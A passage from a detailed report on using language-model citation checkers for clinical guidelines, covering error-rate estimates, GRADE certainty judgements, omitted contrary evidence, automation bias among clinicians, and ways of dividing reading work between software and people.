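One way to estimate the number of missed errors is to apply the error rate from another corpus. In the corpus that Sarol and colleagues' students labelled, about 3% of citations contradicted their source. At that rate, the 57,000 guideline pairs would contain 1,710 contradictions, and the estimated 860 real contradictions among the flagged pairs would mean a recall of about 50%.

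That is a rough estimate. Few if any of the citations in Sarol's corpus come from guidelines, and its labels are uncertain. The students also had the full papers, so they could find contradictions that the abstracts don't show. Guideline panels may describe their sources more carefully than other authors, because several people often review a draft, or less carefully, because they cite so much. The same calculation would give a recall of 75% if the true rate in guidelines were 2%, and 30% if it were 5%.

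If major errors were as common in the guideline pairs as in Baethge and Jergas's review, where the pooled rate was 8.0%, about 4,600 pairs would have one, more than five times the estimate from the flags. Much of the difference comes from how errors are defined, because most major errors would be neutral on Med-V1's scale.

The neutral class is so large that even a low error rate matters. If one in 20 neutral pairs were a real misattribution, the audit would have missed about 1,170 errors, more than the upper limit in the table above. The team could estimate the actual rate by drawing 400 neutral pairs at random and having people check them against the full papers. If 20 proved to be errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 760 to 1,780 missed errors. That range is wide, but it would be a far better basis for estimating recall than a rate taken from other literature. To complete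 the estimate, the team would also need to check a sample of the pairs that the model classed as supported.

### Other checks of guideline references

There is little direct evidence to compare with these results. Few of the studies in Baethge and Jergas's review examined guidelines, and Besançon and colleagues looked only for retracted papers.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested references that ChatGPT-5 supplied for recommendations of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, not the references in the guidelines themselves. Only 49.34% had entirely correct bibliographic details. The paper calls this an upper bound on how many citations are reliable, since nobody checked whether the cited studies were relevant or supported the recommendation. A single medical student graded each response. The result gives guideline panels a reason to check any references they take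 from a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how accurately panels cite on their own.

### The case for using it anyway

Jin and colleagues argue that a checker doesn't need perfect accuracy to be useful. It can give experts a short list of suspicious citations to read. For that, it needs high precision among the most suspicious cases, not equally good performance on all of them.

If a reviewer needed ten minutes per pair, reading all 57,000 pairs would take 9,500 hours, while reading only the 2,700 flagged pairs would take 450. About one flag in three led to a confirmed error. If contradictions occur in 3% of citations, a reviewer choosing pairs at random would have to read about 33 to find one. Nobody is likely to pay for a full reading of every guideline, so without the flagged list, imperfect as it is, the citations would usually go unchecked.

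However, a precision of 32% is not high, especially since the contradictions were the cases the model rated most suspicious. Med-V1 rarely flagged sound citations, with roughly 1,800 unconfirmed flags among some 55,000 other pairs (a specificity of about 97%). But real contradictions are so rare that even a 3% false alarm rate produces twice as many false alarms as correct flags.

The more serious objection is that nobody knows the checker's recall, the share of real errors it detects. Its flags are useful even if it misses many errors, because the panel can correct each one it confirms. But the absence of flags is not good evidence that a guideline's citations are accurate, because the checker doesn't test for wrong populations or use full papers. This limitation applies to most of the articles, which probably had no flags, since there were only 2,700 flags across 6,152 articles.

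Precision matters less for a panel checking its own draft than for a large audit, because the flags and neutral pairs together average only about four sentences per article. A panel could check all of these against the full papers in an afternoon and would find errors such as a result from hospital patients applied to outpatients. Sentences with several references would add to the work, and the audit doesn't show how well Med-V1 handles them.

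## What a correct citation does not establish

A guideline panel could correct every quotation error in its draft and still issue an unsound recommendation. A support check only compares a sentence with its source. It doesn't assess whether the study was well run, whether its result was precise, whether its patients resemble those the guideline covers, or whether other studies found the opposite. It also doesn't weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms and costs.

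In a hypothetical example, a guideline for general practitioners says: "Offer the drug to all adults with this lung disease (strong recommendation). In a randomised trial, it halved hospital admissions (1)." In the trial, 27 of 180 patients on the drug (15%) went into hospital within a year, compared with 54 of 180 on usual care (30%). Any good checker would pass the citation, because the paper exists, its journal has not retracted it, and its results table contains these numbers.

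### How GRADE rates certainty

Many panels judge their evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method for rating how certain a body of evidence is and for turning it into recommendations. Its developers set out the essentials, which they call Core GRADE, in seven *BMJ* articles in 2025. The second, *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), describes four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. Reviewers then consider lowering the rating in five domains:

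| Domain | Question |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could the way the researchers ran the studies have distorted the results? |
| Imprecision | Is the estimate too uncertain to show whether the effect matters to patients? |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree with one another? |
| Indirectness | Do the patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes differ from those in the panel's question? |
| Publication bias | Are there probably unpublished studies with different results? |

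In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt (2025) tells reviewers to rate each study as having a low or high risk of bias, and then to consider how much weight the high-risk studies carry. In the invented trial, the doctors who decided on admissions knew which patients were taking the drug. They may have been slower to admit those patients because they believed in the drug, so the reviewers lower the certainty of the evidence from high to moderate.

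Whether reviewers rate evidence as imprecise depends on the confidence interval and on the smallest difference that patients would consider important. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 52. If the smallest important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval includes effects too small to matter, and reviewers lower the certainty that the benefit is important. They do not lower it if the smallest important difference is 5, because the whole interval is above that threshold. Since the data are the same in both cases, comparing a sentence with its source cannot determine the rating.

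In another of their examples, a review compared a reduced dose of corticosteroids with the standard dose for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The reduced dose led to an estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the confidence interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because that interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, the certainty of the evidence falls by two levels, to low. A guideline that reported only the 21 fewer deaths would quote the review correctly but omit this uncertainty.

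The invented trial seems to do better, since its interval runs from 6.5 to 23.5 percentage points in favour of the drug. But Guyatt and colleagues distrust large effects in small samples, because later studies often fail to reproduce them. If the relative reduction is above 40%, they suggest comparing the number of patients with the number a trial would need to detect a reduction of 20% or 25%. Detecting a 25% reduction from a risk of 30% would take about 1,080 patients. The trial had 360, so the certainty falls again, to low. In GRADE's standard wording, the panel could then say only that the drug "may" reduce admissions.

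### Patients unlike those in the studies

A guideline can describe a trial of hospital patients correctly and then apply its result to patients in general practice, and every citation will still pass the automated check.

Steel, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2014), in *A review of clinical practice guidelines*, measured how often guideline panels rely on research from other settings. They examined all 45 clinical guidelines that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published in 2010 and 2011 and judged 22 relevant to primary care. Those 22 contained 495 research-based recommendations relevant to primary care, which the panels had cited 1,573 publications to support.

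Only 590 of the publications (38%) reported research on patients from primary care or the community. Another 916 did not, and the setting was unclear in 67. The share ranged from 6% in the guideline on delirium to 74% in the one on pregnancy and complex social factors. For chronic heart failure it was 10% (5 of 48).

The 38% may be too high, because a systematic review counted as relevant if just one of its studies came from primary care. Hospital research can still be a reasonable guide to treatment elsewhere, and Steel and colleagues accept that panels must use it when they have nothing better. They object that panels seldom told readers when they were relying on it. For example, NICE recommended beta blockers and ACE inhibitors for all patients with chronic heart failure, although the clear evidence of benefit came from patients with severe disease. A doctor treating mild heart failure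 would have had trouble learning this from the guideline.

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) is less strict, advising that such differences usually don't justify lowering the certainty because a treatment's relative effect seldom changes with the patients' baseline risk. It advises caution only about more serious mismatches, such as trials that measured a laboratory value instead of an outcome that matters to patients.

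These positions are compatible, because the same relative effect prevents fewer events in people at lower risk. Suppose the invented trial recruited from specialist clinics, and only 4% of general practice patients with the disease are admitted to hospital each year. Halving that risk prevents 20 admissions per 1,000 patients, compared with 150 per 1,000 in the trial. If the drug also causes serious bleeding in 20 per 1,000 patients in both settings, the net benefit is large for clinic patients and doubtful for general practice patients. A panel could take the bleeding rate from larger trials in other diseases, since Guyatt and colleagues expect a drug's side effects to be similar whatever the illness.

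### Contrary studies left out

A support check works from the reference list, so it can't detect a study that the list omits. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how such omissions can sustain a belief for years. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed whether the protein and its precursors were abnormally present in these muscles, and mapped the 675 citations linking their statements.

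Four of the most influential papers reported data supporting the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted it. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. They reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands.

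These ten papers received 214 citations, of which 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Loyalty to a laboratory doesn't explain the difference, because two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. One of those two never received another citation from the laboratory's researchers, though they cited other papers with data on beta amyloid 104 times.

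Review articles then spread the belief without adding evidence. Greenberg counted 220,553 supportive chains of citations, in which one paper cites another that cites a third, and 95% of them passed through four reviews by a single research group. The number of chains is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, since each new paper that cites a review can add thousands. A checker would still pass a citation to one of these reviews, because the review does make the claim.

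A good support check would have caught some of the other problems. Three papers cited a study as confirming the belief, although the study had found none of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Some authors stated as fact that the protein accumulates before other damage appears, and cited papers that had only suggested it. Of the 37 citations for that claim, nine led to papers that did not address the order of events.

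Correcting those errors would still have left the critical studies largely uncited. Greenberg simulated a network in which each supportive statement also acknowledged the equivalent contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers became authorities alongside the supportive ones. He studied only one belief and did not test whether it was true. He also allows that many authors may not have known about the critical data, since no review mentioned them.

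Other researchers have used his method to study a treatment, the surgical removal of colorectal cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 51 follow-up studies and 21 other papers that they cited. Only two citations went to an article that questioned whether the operation works. The review clearly takes a side, describing a "frenzy of mutual citation," and a neglected paper can still be wrong. But a panel that took its evidence from those reference lists would probably have missed the main challenge to the operation.

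In the lung disease example, suppose the panel left out two other trials of the same design, with a total of 900 patients. In those trials, 28% of patients on the drug were hospitalized, compared with 30% on usual care. Pooling all three trials reduces the benefit from 50% to 19%. The sample is now large enough, but the trials' results differ. The certainty would therefore stay low, because the reviewers would lower it for inconsistency instead of imprecision.

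### How panels look for evidence

The usual safeguard against selective citing is a systematic review with search rules stated in advance. In *Over half of clinical practice guidelines use non-systematic methods to inform recommendations*, Lunny, Ramasubbu and colleagues (2021) checked a random sample of 50 treatment guidelines from 2017 and 2018 to see how many used this safeguard. To count as systematic, a guideline had to state its question in detail, give criteria for including studies, report a search of at least two databases, and explain how the panel selected studies.

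Only 17 of the 50 (34%) met all four conditions. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 13 points either way, but even if the true share were 47%, the "over half" in the title would still be correct. Some panels may have done more than they reported. However, Lunny and colleagues had already excluded 47 guidelines for having no methods section, so the share of all guidelines with systematic methods is probably lower.

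A systematic review can be biased, for example if it gives too much weight to poor trials. Of the 29 guidelines whose criteria allowed reviews as evidence, only six assessed the risk of bias in those reviews. (A table in the same paper gives five of 50.) Panels that used GRADE were no more likely to have gathered their evidence systematically. A panel can therefore apply the rating procedure carefully to an incomplete set of studies.

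Lunny and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a 2016 guideline from the Canadian Association of Radiologists, which advised women at average risk of breast cancer to start mammography at 40. Two American bodies gave different advice that year. The Canadian association had left out three relevant trials published between 2010 and 2015, and Lunny's team could find no account of its methods.

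Their paper also contains a mistake that a correct citation would spread. According to its discussion, two thirds of the panels did not assess the risk of bias of primary studies and one fifth did not assess that of reviews. In its results, the figures are 40% and 79%. An author who repeated the sentence from the discussion would be quoting the paper faithfully, and a checker that retrieved that sentence would pass the citation.

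### From evidence to a recommendation

The certainty of the evidence is only one part of a panel's decision. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel first considers what patients value and sets the smallest important difference for each outcome. It then weighs the benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the decision is for a whole population.

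A strong recommendation is appropriate when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. Panels should make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate, except in special circumstances.

The invented guideline fails on both counts. Its certainty is low, and the balance of benefit and harm depends on which patients and trials the panel considers:

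| Patients and evidence | Admissions prevented per 1,000 | Extra serious bleeds per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic patients, cited trial only | 150 | 20 |
| General practice patients, cited trial only | 20 | 20 |
| General practice patients, all three trials | 8 | 20 |

The first row could justify a strong recommendation if the evidence were more certain. In the last row, even a free drug would be worth taking only for patients who consider a hospital admission more than twice as bad as a serious bleed. In that case, the panel should withdraw its advice to offer the drug to everyone, but the sentence about the trial would still be correct.

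### What language models can do towards these judgements

Researchers have tested language models most often on risk of bias. The standard tool for randomised trials, Cochrane's RoB 2, asks reviewers to judge each trial in five areas and then overall. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgements on the effect of being assigned to a treatment matched published Cochrane reviews in 57.5% of cases, and the study's own reviewers in 65%. Results by area were:

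| Area of RoB 2 | Match with Cochrane reviews | Match with the study's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 75% | 85% |
| Departures from the assigned treatment | 57.5% | 65% |
| Missing outcome data | 70% | 83.8% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Selective reporting of results | 73.8% | 93.8% |

The gap between the columns partly reflects human disagreement. If the models matched one set of people in 93.8% of judgements on selective reporting and the other in 73.8%, the two sets must have disagreed with each other in at least 20%, so no model could match both on every judgement.

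Other tests had similar results. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports overall agreement well above that of some pairs of human reviewers but clearly below the roughly 80% of the best pairs. On randomisation alone, the model did about as well as people. An older model did worse. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* found only slight to fair agreement with Cochrane's authors and advised against using the model on its own.

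The most favourable result comes from *Can AI assess literature like experts*, which compared ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with human raters on four appraisal tools. The average was 0.422 on an index where lower values mean closer agreement. Models seem to do best when the instructions leave the least to judgement, as agreement was closest on the two tools with well-defined scoring criteria (0.167 and 0.252). If 0.422 is a plain average of the four tools, the other two, including RoB 2, averaged about 0.63.

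The same seems to be true of GRADE's domains. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of software for producing guidelines. One tool from 2025 was 97% accurate for imprecision, 90% for differences between studies and 73% for risk of bias. Imprecision is probably the easiest to assess because it is largely arithmetic once people have chosen a threshold. A 2023 tool scored an F1 of 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency. The two tools' figures are not comparable because the researchers used different measures and data.

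Models may also be too lenient, which would make them a poor safeguard when a panel already favours a treatment. In two studies that Altammami and colleagues describe, GPT-4o rated the quality of whole guidelines using AGREE II, a standard instrument, and scored them higher than people did. In one, its scores were 12.5% higher on average, but for a single guideline they could plausibly be anywhere from 31% lower to 56% higher. It sometimes credited a guideline with steps that the text did not mention. Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, likewise found that their customised model rated slightly more studies as low risk overall than people did.

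The models tested are well behind the best of late 2026, so current ones may do better. GPT-4o already cut the time to appraise a guideline from an hour and a half to under three minutes. A panel could have a model draft the risk-of-bias judgements with the supporting passages and use ordinary software to calculate the intervals and sample sizes, while people make the final judgements.

Software could also look for missing studies. For each claim behind a recommendation, it could search for the most relevant articles, as Jin and colleagues did for their training data, and list any uncited ones that contradict the claim. Such a search might have helped authors in Greenberg's network find the critical papers, but it could not replace a systematic review. One semantic search tool in Altammami and colleagues' review had 88% precision but found only 40% of the relevant articles. None of the 47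 studies tested its software in a working guideline programme, so there is no direct evidence yet that any of these tools improves recommendations.

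## Deciding what people must read

Checking a guideline's 400 citations against the full papers would take one person about 67 hours, at ten minutes per citation. Few panels have that much time, so someone has to decide which citations people read and which are left to software. The choice depends mainly on how many errors the software misses and how reviewers behave after seeing its results.

### One guideline with 400 citations

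Suppose 17% of the 400 citations contain a quotation error, about the pooled rate for medicine. Then 68 citations are wrong and 332 are correct. The checker has a recall of 51%, the figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro with stepwise retrieval in Sarol and colleagues' tests, and an assumed specificity of 80%. It flags 35 of the wrong citations and 66 of the correct ones, 101 in all. It passes the other 299, of which 33 are wrong.

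About two flags in three are therefore false alarms, and a pass is weak reassurance. If *p* is the share of citations that are wrong, *R* the recall and *S* the specificity, the chance that a passed citation is wrong is

(1 − *R*)*p* / [(1 − *R*)*p* + *S*(1 − *p*)]

With these numbers, the risk is 11%, compared with 17% before the check. Anyone who thought a citation worth reading at 17% has nearly as much reason to read it at 11%.

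To compare ways of dividing the work, suppose also that 100 of the 400 citations are high-stakes, meaning that an error in one could change what a doctor does. We assume that errors are equally common in both groups, that the checker performs equally well on both, and that a person who reads a citation against its source always finds any error.

| Arrangement | Citations people read | Hours | Errors found | Errors left | High-stakes errors left |
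|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 17 |
| People only | 400 | 67 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| People read the flagged citations | 101 | 17 | 35 | 33 | 8 |
| People read the flagged citations and every high-stakes one | 176 | 29 | 43 | 25 | 0 |

For a guideline, reading all 100 high-stakes citations is probably a better use of a panel's time than reading only the 101 that the checker flags. Either takes about 17 hours. Reading the high-stakes citations requires no checker and finds all 17 high-stakes errors, while reading the flagged ones finds only nine of those. The flagged citations do contain 35 errors in total, compared with about 17 in 101 citations chosen at random.

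The fourth arrangement takes about 12 more hours and leaves errors only in the background citations. It is the most sensible default for a clinical guideline. For a laboratory paper that no doctor will act on, a journal might have people read only the flagged citations. If a document has just 40 citations, people can read everything in a day.

Real readers also miss errors. If they missed one in five, they would find 54 errors by reading everything, 34 under the fourth arrangement and 28 by reading only the flagged citations. The ranking would stay the same, but about three high-stakes errors would remain even in the arrangements where people read every high-stakes citation.

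### What a better checker would change

The same calculation with other values shows that recall and specificity matter for different reasons.

| Recall | Specificity | Citations flagged | Errors missed | Chance that a passed citation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 80% | 101 | 33 | 11% (1 in 9) |
| 51% | 95% | 51 | 33 | 10% (1 in 10) |
| 80% | 80% | 121 | 14 | 5% (1 in 21) |
| 95% | 95% | 81 | 3 | 1% (1 in 94) |

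Higher specificity saves readers' time. It halves the number of flags in the second row, but the same 33 errors get through. Only higher recall makes a pass much more trustworthy, so a panel choosing between two products should look first at recall, even if the product with higher recall raises more false alarms and is more annoying to use.

In the last row, people would have to read about 80 passed high-stakes citations, which takes 13 hours, to find roughly one more error. A panel could reasonably decide to read only some of them, though it might still want to read every citation that supports a dose. The panel would first need good evidence that the checker performs this well on the kind of citations it uses. In tests on Sarol and colleagues' corpus, recall was far below 95%.

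When fewer citations are wrong, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. If a careful panel had misquoted only 5% of its sources, the original checker would flag 86 citations, but 76 of them would be sound. Readers might then do better to start with the high-stakes citations and treat the remaining flags as optional.

### Whether an imperfect check is better than none

As with the audit of guideline articles, the usual alternative to a weak checker is no systematic check. In the example, following up the flags cuts the errors from 68 to 33. The software would cost about five dollars at He and colleagues' prices. The 33 errors it misses would have been in the guideline anyway.

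Co-authors and peer reviewers sometimes open a source because a sentence looks odd. A report of "299 citations passed" gives them a reason not to, so sources they might otherwise have checked may go unread.

How much this matters depends on how many errors those people were catching before. Suppose that without a checker they would find a share *h* of the 68 errors, leaving 68 × (1 − *h*). Suppose that with a checker, in the worst case, they follow up every flag but never question a pass, which leaves 33. The checker then does harm only if *h* is above 51%, its own recall. For background citations that nobody opens, *h* is close to zero, so people have little checking to give up. For the trials behind a recommendation, which several panel members may already know well, *h* could easily be above 51%.

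The two sides are largely talking about different citations. The checker is most useful for citations that people would not have read anyway, and a pass is most dangerous when it leads them to skip one they would have read. This is the main reason for the fourth arrangement, which prevents people from relying on a pass for the citations that matter most.

### Clinicians who see wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Randomised trials have now studied it in doctors using language models, but for diagnosis, not citations.

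*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

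If scores on the three untouched cases stayed the same, scores on the other three fell by about 28 points. Automation bias accounts for only part of that drop. The comparison group had correct advice on every case and no group worked without advice, so part of the drop comes from not having correct advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to citation checking, because the doctors had to judge whether cited passages supported an answer. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw the answer of a retrieval system built on Llama 4 Scout, rated whether each passage it cited supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

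In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and the system was wrong. The doctors gave up the correct answer in 17 of them. What they thought of the passages made a large difference:

| Doctor's view of the cited passages | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. A doctor who already had doubts might both rate a passage generously and switch answers, so the passage may not have caused the switch. Still, these doctors had committed to an answer before looking at the evidence, and they often mistook a passage on the right subject for proof. Readers can easily make the same mistake with quotation errors, because the source is usually on the right subject.

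The checker passes eight high-stakes errors in the guideline. As a rough estimate, readers would accept about three of them if they deferred to a wrong pass as often as Chanda's doctors deferred overall, and about five if they deferred at the rate for passages that seemed supportive.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. People may likewise trust a citation checker's mistakes after a run of correct results.

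Other studies found smaller effects or none. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they then abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the 7% figure understates how susceptible the experts were to wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

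*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, compared notes from physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes from those who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the model's text. It is weaker evidence of how they would have handled a wrong recommendation, because the trial compared whole notes.

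*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one remedy. In the trial, 72 trained doctors worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic-light colour. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

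The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped. The task may also have been easy for the traffic light, because other models have no particular reason to repeat an error that a researcher planted. They may well share natural errors, such as overlooking the same table. Both cues would still be easy to add to a citation report, which could print "this checker misses about half of all errors" beside the list of passes and mark the citations on which a second checker disagrees.

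### Citations to read whatever the verdict

The rule for moving from abstract to full text governs what the software reads. People need a list of their own, and the panel should draw it up before running the checker so that the verdicts can't influence it. The simplest method is to start from each recommendation and trace back every citation it depends on, including those in the background chapters. Five kinds of citation belong on the list:

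| The citation supports | What the reader looks for in the full paper |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | Whether the patients, setting, comparison and outcome match those in the guideline |
| A dose | The amount, route, frequency and duration, and whether the result held at other doses |
| A harm | The table of adverse events, how long the researchers followed the patients, and who withdrew |
| A contraindication | Whether the study included such patients at all, or excluded them from the start |
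| A numerical effect | The numerator, denominator and time period, whether the figure is relative or absolute, and its confidence interval |

Contraindications need particular care because the relevant evidence is often missing. If a trial excluded pregnant women, a guideline can't cite it to show that the drug is safe in pregnancy, however few adverse events the trial recorded. A checker that searches for sentences about harm could find "no serious adverse events occurred" and pass the citation, missing the exclusion in the eligibility criteria.

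The list of citations people must read has to stay short. If it included 200 of the 400 citations instead of 100, people would spend 42 hours reading about 250 citations, and the panel might as well consider reading all 400. Definitions, disease frequencies and the history of a treatment can usually be left off unless a recommendation depends on them.

A checker's severity labels are no substitute for the list of what people must read. He et al. recommend that experts give priority to citations labelled "major error" and to papers with several of them. But their scheme classes overgeneralisation as a minor error if the source clearly supports at least part of the claim. If a guideline applied a result from hospital patients to outpatients, the citation could therefore be labelled a minor error and reviewed last.

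He and colleagues also suggest that publishers save money by running the checker only on important citations, such as those supporting central conclusions and quantitative findings. That makes sense for a publisher with thousands of papers. A single panel doesn't need to save money on software and should run the checker on every citation, because nobody else will look at the background ones.

### Who should read, and in what order

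Checking a high-stakes citation takes two kinds of knowledge. A clinician in the field can see that two doses are not interchangeable or that the patients in a trial were unusually ill. Someone trained in research methods can see that a figure comes from a subgroup or compares patients with their own earlier scores. Few people are good at both, so the obvious solution is to assign one reader of each kind. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more as the output gets harder to verify. Checking a claim against a full paper is slow, so it is a poor task to give to the most junior person available.

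Readers also need written definitions and practice. Sarol and colleagues' students agreed with a kappa of only 0.31. The three information scientists who labelled He and colleagues' citations reached about 0.75, after several pilot rounds in which the team revised its instructions. The two sets of papers differ, so training may not explain the whole gap. A second reading of the 100 high-stakes citations would bring the total in the example to 46 hours, still well below the 67 hours one person would need to read everything once.

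Neither reader should be the person who wrote the citing sentence. The author knows what the sentence was meant to say and is likely to read that meaning into the source. Someone else should decide whether the passage the author relied on is enough to support the sentence.

The reading itself can follow this order:

1. Read the citing sentence and note what the source would have to show for it to be true.
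2. Read the relevant parts of the full paper, including the tables.
3. Record a verdict and the passage behind it.
4. Look at the checker's verdict and evidence.
5. If they disagree, go back to the paper. Record any change of mind with the reason, and send unresolved cases to a third person.

The first three steps keep the checker from influencing the reader's judgement, and the last two let the reader use anything the checker found. The evidence for this order is suggestive at best. Chanda's doctors also answered first, and still abandoned a third of the correct answers that differed from the system's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources both as a first and as a second opinion, so seeing the AI's answer first does not always harm a doctor's judgement. But reading first adds no work when the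 person has to read the paper anyway, and it leaves a record of what people would have decided alone.

Reviewers should also not see the checker's written explanation until step 4. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

The organiser can easily hide the checker's verdicts on the high-stakes citations, because the reading list includes all 100, both the 25 flagged and the 75 that passed. Background citations are on the list only if the checker flagged them, so their presence reveals the verdict unless the organiser mixes in some that passed.

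### Evidence a reader can verify

At step 4, the reader needs to see what the checker based its verdict on. One option is to make the model quote the source word for word, so that ordinary software can check that the quotation appears there. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 were asked, with and without having to give a supporting quotation, whether each trial accepted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both. They could also decline to answer.

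Depending on the model, 83.3% to 91.2% of runs produced a quotation that matched the abstract exactly, apart from spacing. But another language model judged that only 48.0% to 78.8% of the quotations supported the answers. The answers were mostly right, so the models often gave a correct answer with a quotation that didn't prove it. Requiring quotations also made the models answer slightly less often. For Gemini, the share of usable answers fell from 98.3% to 92.8%.

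Keeping only the answers with supportive quotations raised the macro F1 but left more trials unanswered. This suggests that, in citation checking, a person should review any citation that the checker passes without producing a real and relevant quotation. A language model judged whether the quotations were relevant, though, so this rule reduces the reading people must do but doesn't eliminate it.

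Software that matches quotations must handle numbers carefully. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* describes a strict comparison, which ignores only capitals and spacing, and a looser one, which also removes every character except letters and digits. The looser one ignores a wrong dash or a stray full stop, which is harmless in the name of a mouse strain. In a medical paper, it would treat "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" as identical and drop the minus sign from a confidence interval.

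A second option avoids the matching. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) had language models answer clinical questions using guidelines from NICE and two NHS trusts. In one method, the model received the guideline with numbered lines and returned only the numbers of the relevant lines. Software then printed those lines, so the model could not alter the wording, though it could still select the wrong lines.

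On 96 questions about acute care at University College London Hospital, line selection recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers with the open model gpt-oss-120b, against 83% when the same model copied out sentences. The answers were longer, at 109 words on average instead of 45. Three clinicians from the research team then reviewed the answers against the guidelines:

| Clinicians' rating | Line selection | Prompt for the smallest safe set of sentences |
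|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| Irrelevant to the question | 4.2% | 6.2% |

The word counts favour line selection because the team built this hospital's reference answers from guideline lines. With the longer guidelines from Somerset, where clinicians wrote the reference answers freely, line selection's lead over copying shrank to 57% against 53%. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because the reviewers did not see the reference answers.

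Length is a problem for citation checking. The NICE guidelines averaged about 5,200 words, similar to a full research paper, and line selection returned between 223 and 441 of those words per question, depending on the model. Another method recovered more of the medical terms by using one model call to draft an answer from memory and a second to pick the guideline sentences that supported or corrected it. That would be risky in a support check, where the aim is to find what a particular paper reports, because the draft could steer the search towards what is generally believed.

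Line selection works well for step 4 if the instructions require every line that bears on the claim, including any that limit or contradict it. With the hydralazine paper, a request for the shortest sufficient evidence could return the line about 10 mg and omit the one about 20 mg. Including more lines adds little reading time, since sixty extra words take less than half a minute to read.

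## How to test a checker before and during use

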